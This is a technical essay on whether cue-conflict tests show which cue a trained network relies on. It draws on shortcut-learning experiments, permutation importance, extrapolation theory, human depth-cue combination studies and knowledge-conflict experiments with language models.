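To vary a cue's availability separately from its accuracy, the researchers generated artificial data. Each example began as two numbers, one per cue, and each number's sign indicated the class. The "core" cue was right 90% of the time and the "shortcut" cue at most that often. They turned each number into a vector along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, then added the two vectors to make the input. Lengthening the shortcut's vector made the shortcut more available without making it more accurate.

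After training on 3,200 examples, each network classified 900 test inputs that covered a grid of 30 values for each cue. The score for reliance on the shortcut is equivalent to

|average of ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ·sign(z_c)|

where ŷ is the network's answer, coded as 1 or −1, and z_s and z_c are the shortcut and core values. The cues disagree on half the grid. For a network that classifies the other half correctly, the score works out as the share of conflict inputs on which it follows the shortcut, minus the share on which it follows the core cue. So this is a conflict test. Hermann and colleagues then subtract the score of a statistically optimal classifier, and call the remainder shortcut bias.

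When the cues were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was sufficiently more available, they preferred it even though it was right less often. In one illustrated case, this bias was 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1. The bias was stronger in deeper networks.

Under several simplifying approximations, a mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks gives a rule for the trade-off between a cue's scale and its predictivity. In networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the cue with the larger a·μ has more influence, where a is the cue's scale and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, which rises with predictivity. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, compared with 1.04 for a cue that is right 85% of the time. By this rule, the less accurate cue has more influence once its scale is more than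 about 1.24 times the other's.

Networks with only linear units showed little bias in the experiments. This is compatible with the two-weight example, where a linear network relied more on the larger cue, because the cues in that example always agreed. In the experiments' training data they sometimes disagreed, and errors on those examples could correct the weights. The networks that Hermann and colleagues tested had therefore already seen some conflict.

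The team found the same with photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird indicated the right class 99% of the time, and the team varied how reliably the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on conflict images fell far more than it would for an optimal classifier. The networks followed the bird more often when the team shrank the background in the training images, cut patches out of it or removed its colour. Conflict responses therefore depend predictably on the training data.

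An informal set of experiments on language models found a similar regularity for cues that were fully tied. The experimenters took 37 properties of text, each with two values, such as Spanish or English and code or prose. They paired them up in 663 ways and trained the model Qwen3-1.7B on each pair, for instance to tell Spanish code from English prose. They then gave it Spanish prose and English code, and measured how strongly it favoured one property's answer over the other's. A single number for each property, called its feature strength, predicted most of the results:

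margin of A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

The margin is in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. When the experimenters left out a pair and estimated the strengths from the other pairs, they predicted that pair's winner correctly 92.4% of the time. When A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C in 98.4% of cases.

AI tools carried out most of the work in these experiments, and according to the write-up, at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong. When the experimenters trained a second kind of classifier, which reads the language model's internal activity without changing the model, the feature strengths were only loosely related to the first set. Feature strength therefore depends on the training method as well as the cue, and a ranking from one method may not hold for another.

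*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) extends the two-property account by proposing versions of both measures for realistic datasets, where nobody has set a cue's availability by hand. It estimates availability from the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation of how a network learns that indicates how quickly the network will pick up a given cue.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, tested whether different architectures make the same trade-off. Each cue was a string of bits, and its answer depended on whether a hidden half of the bits contained an odd number of ones. Longer strings made a cue less available, and random errors made it less predictive. Transformers handled errors better than simple feed-forward networks did, but handled longer strings worse. The transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and a different training setup, so architecture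 may not fully explain the difference. Paren measured accuracy, not responses to conflict. Still, the results suggest that a trade-off measured on one kind of network may not hold for another, even if both prefer cues that are predictive and available.

These regularities are good evidence that conflict responses are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence of which cue a network relied on, because a consistent inductive bias could also make networks extrapolate consistently.

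### From the function to its training answers

Whether a conflict response also reveals what produced the network's answers in training depends on how the network combines its cues.

Suppose that the network adds up a separate contribution from each cue:

f(x1, x2) = g1(x1) + g2(x2)

Changing x1 from 1 to −1 then changes the output by g1(1) − g1(−1), whatever the value of x2. The difference between the two training outputs splits into the same parts:

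f(1, 1) − f(−1, −1) = [g1(1) − g1(−1)] + [g2(1) − g2(−1)]

For a network of this kind, the defenders are right that conflict responses reveal reliance. Conflict inputs measure each bracket separately, so they show exactly how much each cue contributed to telling the training classes apart.

Now take a network that averages the cues when they are close and follows cue 2 when they are far apart:

f(x1, x2) = (x1 + x2)/2 if x1 and x2 differ by at most 1, and x2 otherwise

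On (1, 1), weakening either cue to 0.5 lowers the output to 0.75, so both cues matter equally near the training data. The output is −1 on the conflict input (1, −1) and 1 on (−1, 1), so someone running a conflict test would conclude that the network follows cue 2 and ignores cue 1.

If a network adds the contributions of its cues, its outputs on the two training inputs must have the same sum as its outputs on the two conflict inputs. Unequal sums prove that the cues interact, but cues can also interact when the sums are equal. The network above passes this check because both sums are zero.

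People can build such networks on purpose. Taufiq and colleagues describe an attack on interventional Shapley values in which a model decides real cases entirely by a sensitive feature such as race. The attacker changes the model's behaviour only on unrealistic combinations of inputs, which reduces the sensitive feature's Shapley value to zero. The calculation uses the model's actual responses but still leads to a false conclusion about how the model treats real people.

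A defender can reply that ordinary training has no attacker. If the cues never disagreed, training never rewarded the network for detecting disagreement and changing its rule, so it would be surprising if it learned to do so. This is reasonable, but it is itself a claim about inductive bias. A network can also treat conflicts differently without learning a special rule for them. A ReLU unit that receives both cues may be active when they agree and inactive when they disagree, so that the effect of one cue depends on the other.

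In some of the language-model experiments, the property the model followed depended on how the properties were paired in training. A model trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones followed mood on conflict inputs. When the experimenters instead paired confident with sad and hedged with happy, the model followed confidence. If each property made its own fixed contribution, reversing the pairing should not have changed which one the model followed. Such reversals were exceptions, and the experimenters could not explain when they happen.

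To infer from conflict responses which cue produced the training answers, a researcher therefore needs evidence that the network handles conflict and training inputs in the same way. The researcher could weaken each cue gradually and compare its effect near the training data with its effect in a full conflict, or check whether the same internal units carry that effect in both cases.

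## The view that conflict responses are extrapolation

Psychologists had much the same argument about people decades before anyone argued over whether neural networks' conflict responses are extrapolation.

### Brunswik's case against untying variables

The psychologist Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, wanted experimenters to sample real situations from ordinary life instead of building artificial ones. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, review his reasons. In one standard experiment, observers judge the sizes of objects that all stand at the same distance. An object's size and the size of its image on the retina vary separately in everyday life, but at a fixed distance a larger object always casts a larger image, so the experiment can't show which of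 the two sizes the observers respond to.

The usual way to separate correlated variables is a factorial design, which combines every level of one variable with every level of another equally often. Brunswik objected that such designs separate variables that occur together in nature and can produce combinations that could not occur there. In 1955 he complained that experimenters can hardly tell whether an experiment is typical or "more like a bearded lady at the fringes of reality". The shape and texture test is a factorial design because it pairs cat shapes with elephant skin as often as with cat fur.

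Brunswik thought this matters because perception is adapted to an environment where cues are imperfect and overlap, so people learn to substitute one cue for another. In an example from Dhami and colleagues, a judge predicting whether a defendant will abscond may usually rely on the defendant's community ties but use age when that information is missing. An experiment that separates such cues may change the process it is meant to measure.

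This part of the argument is weaker for networks trained on perfectly tied cues. People learn to substitute one cue for another because cues are sometimes missing or unreliable. If colour and shape were present and agreed in every training image, the network had no chance to learn when to switch between them. But a network trained on photographs could well have learned some substitution, because fur may be out of focus and outlines may be hidden.

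Brunswik's alternative, representative design, preserves the natural relations between variables and separates their effects afterwards, in the analysis. In a study from 1944, an experimenter followed a student through her daily routine over four weeks, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. The experimenter then measured the object's size, its distance and its projected size. With 180 such situations, a researcher can ask whether her estimates followed the object's real size after allowing for its projected size. One tool for this is the partial correlation:

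r(y, 1 given 2) = (r_y1 − r_y2·r_12) / √((1 − r_y2²)(1 − r_12²))

Here r_y1 and r_y2 are the correlations of the response with each cue, and r_12 is the correlation between the cues. If the cues are perfectly correlated, r_12 is 1 and r_y1 equals r_y2, so the numerator and denominator are both zero and the formula is undefined.

Suppose two yes-or-no cues disagree in only two of the 180 situations. The formula again gives a number, but it depends almost entirely on the responses in those two situations, which are naturally occurring conflict inputs. Representative design therefore cannot separate perfectly tied cues, so a researcher has to either use situations from outside the environment or leave the question unanswered. Brunswik admitted that his method was formidably difficult, and he expected designs that mixed the two approaches to become more common.

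### Shuffled features

Shuffling one column of a table raises the same problem when the columns are correlated, and Hooker and Mentch explain how the extrapolation leads to misleading results.

Hooker and Mentch's clearest demonstration has a target equal to x1 plus a little noise, so a second feature, x2, has no effect. The features have a correlation of 0.9, so the data lie in a band along the diagonal, and the corners where one feature is high and the other low are nearly empty. They trained a random forest on 200 points, repeated this 100 times, and averaged the results. The predictions roughly followed x1 alone inside the band, but also changed with x2 in the corners.

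This happens because of how decision trees extrapolate. A tree divides the input space into boxes and predicts the average target of the training points in each box. A box that covers the empty corner where x1 is high and x2 is low must also include part of the band. In some trees it includes points with high x1, and in others it includes points with low x2, which also have low x1. The forest averages its trees' predictions, so its prediction for the corner is too low. Shuffling x2 moves many points into the corners, which changes the predictions and makes x2 look important.

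The forest does respond to x2 in the corners, so the shuffling test measured its behaviour correctly. But the forest made little use of x2 on data like its training data, so the score would mislead anyone who read it as a description of the forest's ordinary predictions. Neural networks had a different problem, because the 100 small networks that Hooker and Mentch trained on such data disagreed with each other far more outside the band than inside it.

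Their ten-feature simulation also shows when extrapolation causes ranking errors. When no features were correlated, forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked the features correctly. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks often ranked that pair above a feature with a 20% larger effect. More training data removed the error for weak correlations but only reduced it for strong ones. The linear models still ranked the features correctly at 0.9, because a linear model has the same slopes everywhere and the true relationship was linear.

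The harm varies between models. When Borgonovo and colleagues repeated this simulation, free shuffling inflated the pair's importance in their random forest. In their neural network, which fitted the data better, the pair's importance was about what it would have been without the correlation. A regression on Boston house prices that included interactions between pairs of features did much worse. When they computed Shapley values for it, they had to use its predictions for impossible houses. For a house worth 8.8 on the dataset's scale, one of these predictions was −1,000.

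The remedies keep the altered data close to the real data. Conditional shuffling varies only the part of a feature that the other features cannot predict. For two normally distributed features with correlation ρ, that part makes up 1 − ρ² of the feature's variance. This share is 0.19 at a correlation of 0.9, about 0.02 at 0.99, and zero when the features are perfectly correlated.

Borgonovo and colleagues propose three methods, and the first two would leave the data unchanged if the cues were tied. The first converts every feature to a normal scale, predicts it from the other features, shuffles only the prediction errors and converts the result back. With tied cues the prediction errors are all zero, so the shuffled table is identical to the original. The second replaces a feature with a "knockoff", an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features. With tied cues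 the copy has to equal the original, because it preserves a perfect correlation.

The third method divides a feature's range into narrow intervals and moves each value only to the ends of its own interval. If tied cues vary continuously, this makes them disagree, but only slightly. In the ten-feature test, one importance score based on this method ranked the features wrongly, and another treated the correlated pair as uncorrelated.

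Retraining avoids extrapolation but measures historical reliance instead. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, Hooker and Mentch found that temperature ranked as important when they shuffled it, but as unimportant when they also trained a new forest on the shuffled data. The new forest could presumably recover most of the information from related features.

### What the data did not teach

Hase and colleagues name two influences on a network's output besides its training data. One is the model's prior, the tendencies its design gives it before it sees the data. The other is the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Both somewhat affect the output on ordinary inputs too, but there the training data limit their effect.

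Hase and colleagues call explanations affected in this way "socially misaligned". Their remedy is to make the altered inputs familiar to the model during training. They trained language models to classify texts, and added to each training batch a second copy of every text with the same label but with 50% to 95% of its words removed. Accuracy on ordinary test data fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. The training also almost eliminated standard models' sensitivity to how the researchers removed a word, for example whether they deleted it or replaced it with a placeholder.

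The explanations changed as well. One common score measures how far a model's confidence drops when researchers remove the words an explanation marks as important. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, explanations found by random search scored 55.8 for standard models and 31.6 for models trained on incomplete texts. Hase and colleagues take such differences as a sign that unfamiliar inputs heavily influence the scores.

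That reading is reasonable, but the models differed in more than their familiarity with gaps. Training on incomplete texts encourages a model to use many words and not depend on any particular one, so the lower score may partly reflect a real change in what the model relied on. The comparison also does not measure how much of an explanation comes from the seed or the prior, and Hase and colleagues say their method may not remove either influence completely.

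This remedy would be hard to apply to conflict tests. A film review with half its words missing can keep its original label, but a blue triangle has no correct label if blue has always meant class 3 and triangles have always meant class 2. Whichever label the researcher chose would teach the network to prefer one cue, and the test would then measure that newly taught preference.

### Evidence from images

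If conflict images are far from anything in the training data, networks should have trouble recognising them at all. Kim and colleagues checked this for the standard shape and texture images. Researchers usually consider only the 16 categories in the test, so a network whose first choice is "rabbit" can still count as having answered "cat". When all of its labels were considered, the average ImageNet-trained CNN named the shape on 4% of the images and the texture on 21%, compared with 20% and 30% when only the 16 categories were.

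So on about three-quarters of the images, the networks' first choice was neither the shape nor the texture. The strength of their preference for texture over shape also depends heavily on which labels the researcher allows. Calculated from these averages, shape bias would be 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted set, so the networks favor texture in both cases.

Kim and colleagues then made their own images, which show one cue at a time. For shape, they drew an object's contours in white on black. For texture, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them. CNNs named the right class for 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images. People also found these images easier:

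| | Standard conflict images | Kim and colleagues' images |
|---|---|---|
| **CNNs, shape** | 4% | 46% |
| **CNNs, texture** | 21% | 63% |
| **People, shape** | 78% | 99% |
| **People, texture** | 42% | 87% |
| **Agreement between people, shape** | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| **Agreement between people, texture** | 0.29 | 0.80 |

The agreement figures are values of Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when people always give the same answer and 0 when they agree no more than chance. People agreed poorly about texture in the standard images, so some of the networks' trouble may come from images that nobody can read well rather than from extrapolation.

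The two sets are not directly comparable, because Kim and colleagues chose ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries, and their images contain no competing cue. But white contours on a black background are also unlike photographs, and the networks still recognised nearly half of them. A network can therefore recognise some images outside its training distribution.

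A network's measured texture preference also depends on the choice of images. Kim and colleagues report a texture preference of 0.77 for ResNet-50 on the standard images and 0.49, almost no preference, on their own images. The second figure compares how well the network recognises each cue alone, so it does not show which cue the network would follow when the two conflict, but it does indicate that a preference for texture in the standard test need not mean the network is bad at recognising shapes.

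A more direct test would vary how unfamiliar a conflict image is to see whether the preference changes. Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, report figures that look like such a test. They trained a ResNet-50 on ten categories and gave it images from the standard conflict set. The network chose the texture for 55.1% of the 450 images whose shape and texture both came from those ten categories, and for 70.3% of the 300 images whose shape came from a category it had not trained on, such as a truck. They conclude that the network depends more on texture when the shape is unfamiliar.

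The design does not support that conclusion. The network had only ten possible answers, so "truck" was not available to it. On the first set of images it had named the shape 19.1% of the time, and on the second set those answers had to go elsewhere. If we leave the shape answers out of the first set, texture accounts for 55.1 out of the remaining 80.9 points, or 68%. That is nearly the 70.3% observed on the second set. The same calculation for the other five networks in the study predicts slightly higher texture rates than the ones they actually had. The increase therefore seems to come almost entirely from the missing answer. (The ResNet-50 figures also come from a single training run.)

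Another result in the same study fits the view that texture did influence the answers. When the team added a moderate level of speckle noise, which damages fine texture more than outline, the rate at which the ResNet-50 named the shape rose from 19.1% to 40.9%. At the highest noise level the rate fell to 34.9%, presumably because the noise had begun to hide the shapes too.

### When extrapolation is regular

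Defenders of conflict tests can reply that extrapolation need not be arbitrary. Several theories now describe how networks behave outside their training data, and they predict different responses to conflict inputs.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied plain feed-forward networks with ReLU units. They found that along any direction from the origin, the output soon follows a straight line outside the range of the training data. They proved this for very wide two-layer networks and confirmed it in experiments with networks of various depths and widths. For conflict inputs, this means that once the cues are strong enough, strengthening both in the same proportion will not keep changing which one wins. The result does not determine which cue wins, because the slope depends on the direction and the training data.

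Xu and colleagues also proved that such a network will learn a linear rule correctly everywhere if its training data extend in every direction from the origin. They note that spurious correlations break this condition, for example when camels appear only in deserts. Tied cues are the extreme case, because all the training inputs in the two-weight example lie on a single line.

For very wide networks, the theory gives a formula for the output on any input, averaged over random starting weights:

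f(x) = a₁·K(x, x₁) + a₂·K(x, x₂) + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the training inputs. K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how similar two inputs are to the network, and the weights a₁, a₂ and so on are set so that the formula fits the training data. In a plain feed-forward network, K depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. With targets of 1 for (1, 1) and −1 for (−1, −1), a₁ and a₂ are equal and opposite. The conflict input (1, −1) is at right angles to both training inputs, so it is equally similar to each, and the output is zero. On average, networks therefore favor neither cue, though a single network may favor one because of its starting weights.

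If cue 2 is three times as large, the training inputs are (1, 3) and (−1, −3). The conflict input (1, −3) makes an angle of about 37 degrees with (−1, −3) and 143 degrees with (1, 3), so it is much closer in direction to the input with the same value of cue 2. For a two-layer ReLU network without constant terms, the output is −0.8, the same as for the linear network with the same data. The theory therefore predicts the same consistent preference for the larger cue.

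Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, apply this kind of theory to new combinations of familiar properties, which is what conflict inputs are. They assume that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many properties they share. For inputs with two properties, they prove that the output on a combination from training has the form

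f = f₁(shape) + f₂(colour) + f₁₂(shape and colour together)

while the output on a new combination has only the first two terms. The third term is specific to the pair, so it vanishes when the pair never occurred in training. Experiments with convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers agreed with the theory on tasks that such sums can solve.

In the small grid from the beginning, suppose that identical inputs have a similarity of 1, inputs that share one property have 0.3, and inputs that share nothing have 0. A blue ellipse from training then scores 1 for class 3, with 0.3 coming from colour, 0.3 from shape, and 0.4 from their combination. A blue triangle shares its colour with the blue ellipse and its shape with the green triangle, so it scores 0.3 for class 3 and 0.3 for class 2. The conflict test therefore measures colour and shape correctly but misses the contribution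 of their combination, which is the largest.

In this example, the theory predicts that neither cue will dominate, because it gives every shared property equal weight. Real networks do rely on some cues more than others, so their measure of similarity must give some properties more weight. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks rely more on cues that are easy to extract.

The results in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) are less helpful to defenders. As inputs become less like the training data, a network's output often drifts towards a constant, close to the best guess it could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, this guess is the frequency of each class in the training data. Kang and colleagues saw the drift on eight datasets of images and text, with several kinds of network. They measured how unfamiliar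 a set of inputs was by training a small model to tell it apart from the training data.

Their explanation is that training tunes each layer to the patterns that training inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs match those patterns less well, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's built-in constants largely determine the output. Exceptions include adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to cause mistakes.

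If this happens with conflict inputs, a network trained on the three-class grid would give each class a probability close to one-third. Suppose it gives a blue triangle 36% for the colour's class, 33% for the shape's class and 31% for the third class. The conflict test counts this as a colour response, just as it would if the network had given the colour's class 98%. Researchers should therefore record the probabilities as well as the top answer, so that they can tell a strong preference from a weak one. The low recognition rates that Kim and colleagues found are consistent with a drift towards equal probabilities but do not establish it, because a network can also be confident in a wrong answer.

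The drift towards a constant does not necessarily contradict the straight lines of Xu and colleagues, which can rise without limit, because the two groups moved away from the training data in different ways. Xu and colleagues made the inputs larger and larger, whereas Kang and colleagues used sketches, noise, rotations and other changes that leave images within a normal range. Conflict images also stay within a normal range, so they are closer to the shifts Kang and colleagues used.

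Architecture also affects how a network extrapolates. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied layer normalisation, a common step that rescales the signals inside a network. They proved that in very wide networks, a single such step keeps the average output bounded for every input, while networks without one can give arbitrarily large outputs. In their experiments, when both kinds were trained on the same points from simple curves, ordinary networks continued the local trend beyond the data, while networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off. They also showed that, even with layer normalisation, some parameter settings fit the training data perfectly and still produce unlimited values elsewhere. The guarantee therefore depends on which of the settings that fit gradient descent reaches.

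These results count against the claim that conflict responses are arbitrary, but a regular response is not always evidence of reliance. An output that has drifted all the way to a constant is perfectly predictable but contains no information about either cue. A conflict response is informative to the extent that the same terms also help produce the training answers, as the separate contributions of shape and colour do in Lippl and Stachenfeld's account. If colour contributed 0.5 and shape 0.1 to the network's answer on a blue ellipse, colour would contribute more than shape, but the other 0.4 would come from the combination of the two, which no conflict input can measure.

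## The view that only small conflicts are informative

Vision scientists who study depth perception make conflicting stimuli less unnatural by keeping the conflict small. Someone looking at a table can judge its depth from several cues. The texture looks finer further away, the nearer parts shift more when the viewer moves, and the two eyes receive slightly different images. Because perception is noisy, the depths that these cues indicate rarely match exactly, even in an ordinary room. A slight artificial disagreement therefore falls within everyday experience, which partly answers Brunswik's complaint about combinations that never occur in nature.

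### Measuring a cue's weight

Landy, Maloney and colleagues (1995), in *Measurement and Modeling of Depth Cue Combination*, call their version of this method perturbation analysis, after a technique in engineering. They assume that when two cues nearly agree, the perceived depth d is a weighted average of the depths d₁ and d₂ that the cues indicate:

d = a₁·d₁ + a₂·d₂, where a₁ + a₂ = 1

If both cues indicate the same depth and the researcher shifts cue 2 alone by a small amount Δcue, perceived depth changes by Δdepth = a₂·Δcue. The weight of cue 2 is therefore

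a₂ = Δdepth / Δcue

The researchers cannot measure perceived depth directly, so they find it by matching. The observer sees two objects side by side, one with a slight conflict between depth cues and one in which the cues agree, and says which looks deeper. The researchers vary the depth of the second object until the observer picks each object equally often.

The objects in these experiments looked like the front half of a stretched tin can, covered in dark spots and rocking back and forth. The shapes of the spots gave a texture cue to depth, and their movement gave a motion cue. Motion indicated a depth of 6.6 cm throughout, while texture indicated depths from 4.4 to 8.8 cm. Plotted against the depth indicated by texture, the matched depths fell on a straight line with a slope of 0.46, which is the weight of texture. When texture indicated 7.7 cm, 1.1 cm more than motion did, the observer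 would see a depth of about 6.6 + 0.46 × 1.1 = 7.1 cm. A weight below 0 or above 1 would have counted against the model.

An observer who followed texture on some trials and motion on others could also produce an intermediate weight. Landy, Maloney and Young considered this possibility in *Psychophysical estimation of the human depth combination rule*, for an earlier experiment in which the observer, one of the researchers, gave texture a weight of 0.62. Switching between cues would make judgements less consistent as the cues moved apart, but this observer's judgements stayed about equally consistent.

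The same ambiguity arises with networks. A weight of 0.5, averaged over many images, could come from a network that blends texture and shape in every image or from one that follows texture in half the images and shape in the rest. Telling them apart would require looking at the responses to individual images.

### What happens when the conflict grows

Averaging makes little sense when cues disagree wildly. In an example from the earlier paper, five cues place an object 2 metres away and a sixth places it 20 metres away. If all six had equal weight, the average would be 5 metres, which none of the cues supports. It would be better to ignore the sixth cue.

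An influence curve shows whether observers discount extreme cues. It plots how much a cue changes the perceived depth against how far that cue departs from the others. If observers do discount extreme cues, the curve is roughly a straight line for small discrepancies, with a slope equal to the cue's weight, and then falls back towards zero for larger ones. If the weights are fixed, the curve is a straight line throughout.

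According to Landy and colleagues, people combine cues normally if the discrepancy between them is typical of real scenes, and otherwise have to do something else, such as choosing one cue. They compare this to a "reality check". An experiment that used only extreme conflicts would measure this other response. In one such experiment, people saw a display in which movement suggested a solid rotating object while the images in the two eyes suggested a flat one. They saw depth, and the experimenter inferred that motion overrides the difference between the two eyes' images. When Landy and colleagues showed similar displays to a large number of people, many said they could see both the depth and the flatness. They warn that results from extreme conflict "need not reflect what the visual system does under natural viewing conditions".

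The influence curve they drew for depth was hypothetical, and the evidence at the time was mixed. In some of their own experiments, the weights changed as the conflict grew, and in others they did not. In another group's study, fixed weights fitted the results from agreement to strong conflict. The theory also could not be used to predict which of two conflicting cues would lose weight. An outlier among six cues is obvious, but when there are only two, each is equally far from the other. The shape and texture test has the same limitation because it also uses two cues.

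Girshick and Banks (2009) found clearer evidence in a study of how people judge the slant of a surface from texture and binocular disparity, the difference between the two eyes' images. According to Rideaux and Welchman (2018), in *Proscription supports robust perceptual integration by suppression in human visual cortex*, the perceived slant in that study was a compromise between the cues when the conflict was small. As the conflict grew, perception first moved away from the more reliable cue and then returned to it. Banks, in *Combining Information to Perceive 3d Layout*, likewise describes a weighted sum that gives way to "robust" behaviour when the conflict is large.

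The best argument for small conflicts is that a large conflict can hide a cue that people ordinarily use. A researcher who had used only large conflicts would have seen almost no influence from the less reliable cue, even though it contributes to perception when the cues nearly agree.

Rideaux and Welchman also offer some evidence that strong conflict involves a separate process. In their model of the brain, some units respond most to combinations of cues that real objects do not produce, and these units suppress the compromise between the cues. To test this, they measured GABA, a chemical that inhibits neurons, in a brain area that helps combine depth cues. Among 18 people, those with more GABA were better at judging slant when the cues conflicted (a correlation of 0.75), but not when the cues agreed (0.10). The sample is small and correlation does not establish cause, but the result fits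 the idea that judgements under conflict depend on a process that matters little when the cues agree.

### How small is small enough?

Vision scientists usually measure conflicts in just-noticeable differences, the smallest differences between two stimuli that an observer can detect. Scheller, Aston and colleagues (2026), in *Learning new perceptual skills*, follow a standard recommendation to set the conflict at 1.5 of these units. The conflict must be large enough for its effect to stand out from measurement noise, but small enough not to be obvious, because people who notice a discrepancy are less likely to combine the cues. The researchers shifted the cue equally often in each direction so that observers would not adapt to the conflict.

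A weight measured with a small conflict shows how much a cue affects the answers on average, but not how the observer uses it. Scheller and colleagues taught people to associate the pitch of a tone with distance, then tested them with pitch and binocular disparity together. When the researchers made disparity noisier, 50 of 55 people gave more weight to pitch, as they should if they combine cues well. But for the group as a whole, judgements were no more precise with both cues than with the better one alone. The researchers suggest that people may have switched between the cues instead of averaging them.

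The right size for a conflict also depends on the task. *Perceptual Incongruence Influences Bistability and Cortical Activation* reports that people typically saw a single intermediate slant even when the two cues differed by 20 or 40 degrees, so a physically large conflict can still be small enough for people to reconcile the cues.

### A network that switches cues

The following function shows how much the size of the conflict could matter in a network:

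f(x1, x2) = x1 if x1 and x2 differ by less than 0.5, and x2 otherwise

It gives the right answer whenever the cues are tied. Starting from the ordinary input (1, 1), suppose that a researcher lowers cue 2 by different amounts and calculates its weight each time:

| Cue 2 lowered by | Input | Output | Weight of cue 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | (1, 0.8) | 1 | 0 |
| **0.4** | (1, 0.6) | 1 | 0 |
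| **0.6** | (1, 0.4) | 0.4 | 1 |
| **2** | (1, −1) | −1 | 1 |

Small conflicts indicate that the network ignores cue 2, while large conflicts indicate that it follows cue 2 completely. The result from small conflicts is correct for training, because the network computes all its training answers from cue 1. But if the network switched to cue 2 at a difference of 0.01 instead of 0.5, even a conflict of 0.2 would give the wrong result. Since a researcher doesn't know in advance where a network might switch, it is safer to test conflicts of several sizes and check whether the weight approaches a constant value as the conflict shrinks.

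Most networks give the same output every time for the same input, so measurement noise does not limit how small the conflict can be. The researcher can even compute the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the output with respect to each input. The slope for cue 2 is the weight the researcher would measure with an infinitesimally small conflict.

Small conflicts have another advantage over large ones. A full conflict divides the training answers correctly between the cues only if the network adds up a separate contribution from each. For tiny changes, this holds for any smooth function. If both cues rise together by a tiny amount t, the output changes by

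(slope for cue 1 + slope for cue 2) × t

Adding up these changes along the line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) splits the whole difference between the two training outputs into one part per cue, even if the cues interact. This works only if the cues can vary gradually, and the inputs on the line may be unlike the training data.

Classifiers raise a practical difficulty. On the input (1, 0.8), both cues are positive and indicate the same class, so the network's choice of class reveals nothing. The researcher has to look at how strongly the network favours that class. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) does this for models that take both images and text, using log-odds. In the simplest version of its theory, the image and the text each shift the log-odds by as much in combination as they would alone:

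log-odds with both = starting log-odds + shift from image + shift from text

A less reliable source produces a smaller shift, so the model weights the sources, but its answer need not lie between them. A researcher can test this by measuring the shift from each source separately and comparing the sum of the shifts with the response to both sources together.

### Experiments that vary the conflict

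Experiments on networks that estimate depth from photographs are the closest match to the human experiments, because the networks' estimates can fall between the values that two cues indicate. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019) describes altering images, for instance by adding conflicting cues, and looking for corresponding changes in the estimated depths.

More recent work applies the method used to study people to models that take images and text. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, found that capable models often adjust to noise roughly as a Bayesian observer would, though accurate models were not always robust. When they blurred an image but left its written version intact, many of the nine models gave the image less weight.

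*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) uses small conflicts, with image and text values that differ by 0.05 or 0.10. The researchers calculated ideal weights from each model's errors with one cue at a time. The ideal weights for the image ranged from 0.15 to 0.54 across models, and the actual weights from 0.01 to 0.49. The two models that were worst at reading the ruler in the image also fell furthest below their ideal weights. But the text stated a range of values, and the image's value lay outside that range in 39% of the conflict trials, so a numerically small conflict can still be a plain contradiction.

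In a second experiment, the same researchers showed models objects in the wrong colour. When the image was clear, the models reported the colour in the image 64% to 79% of the time. This experiment set the image against what the models had already learned about the object, not against a written statement, so the results do not show that models follow the image in large conflicts but not in small ones.

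Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) came closer to measuring an influence curve in *ClashEval*. They gave six language models 1,294 questions along with documents that contained the answers, and altered the answers in the documents by varying amounts. They multiplied some numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, and changed names slightly ("Bob Green" to "Rob Greene") or absurdly ("Blob Lawnface"). The further the document's answer was from the model's own, the less often the model adopted it.

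For example, GPT-4o's own answer to a question about the maximum daily dose of a drug was 20 mg. When the document gave 45 mg, the model answered 45, and when it gave 300 mg, the model went back to 20. The formula for a cue's weight gives the document a weight of 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Not every case follows this pattern. The same model did not use a figure of 12 mg for the drug, but it used an Olympic skating time that was ten times too long.

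These results show that the size of a conflict can reverse the conclusion about which source a model follows. They are weaker evidence about tied cues, because a language model's training text contains many sources that disagree, and the model could have learned from them to distrust absurd figures. A network trained on perfectly tied cues had no chance to learn this.

Studies of attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words, also provide evidence. Earlier researchers had found that some heads promote information from the document and others promote memorised facts. But Li and colleagues (2025), as reviewed in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), found that heads can exchange these roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. This supports the worry that strong and weak conflicts engage different mechanisms. It also suggests that keeping conflicts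 fairly small may not be enough, if a slight change in size can alter the mechanism.

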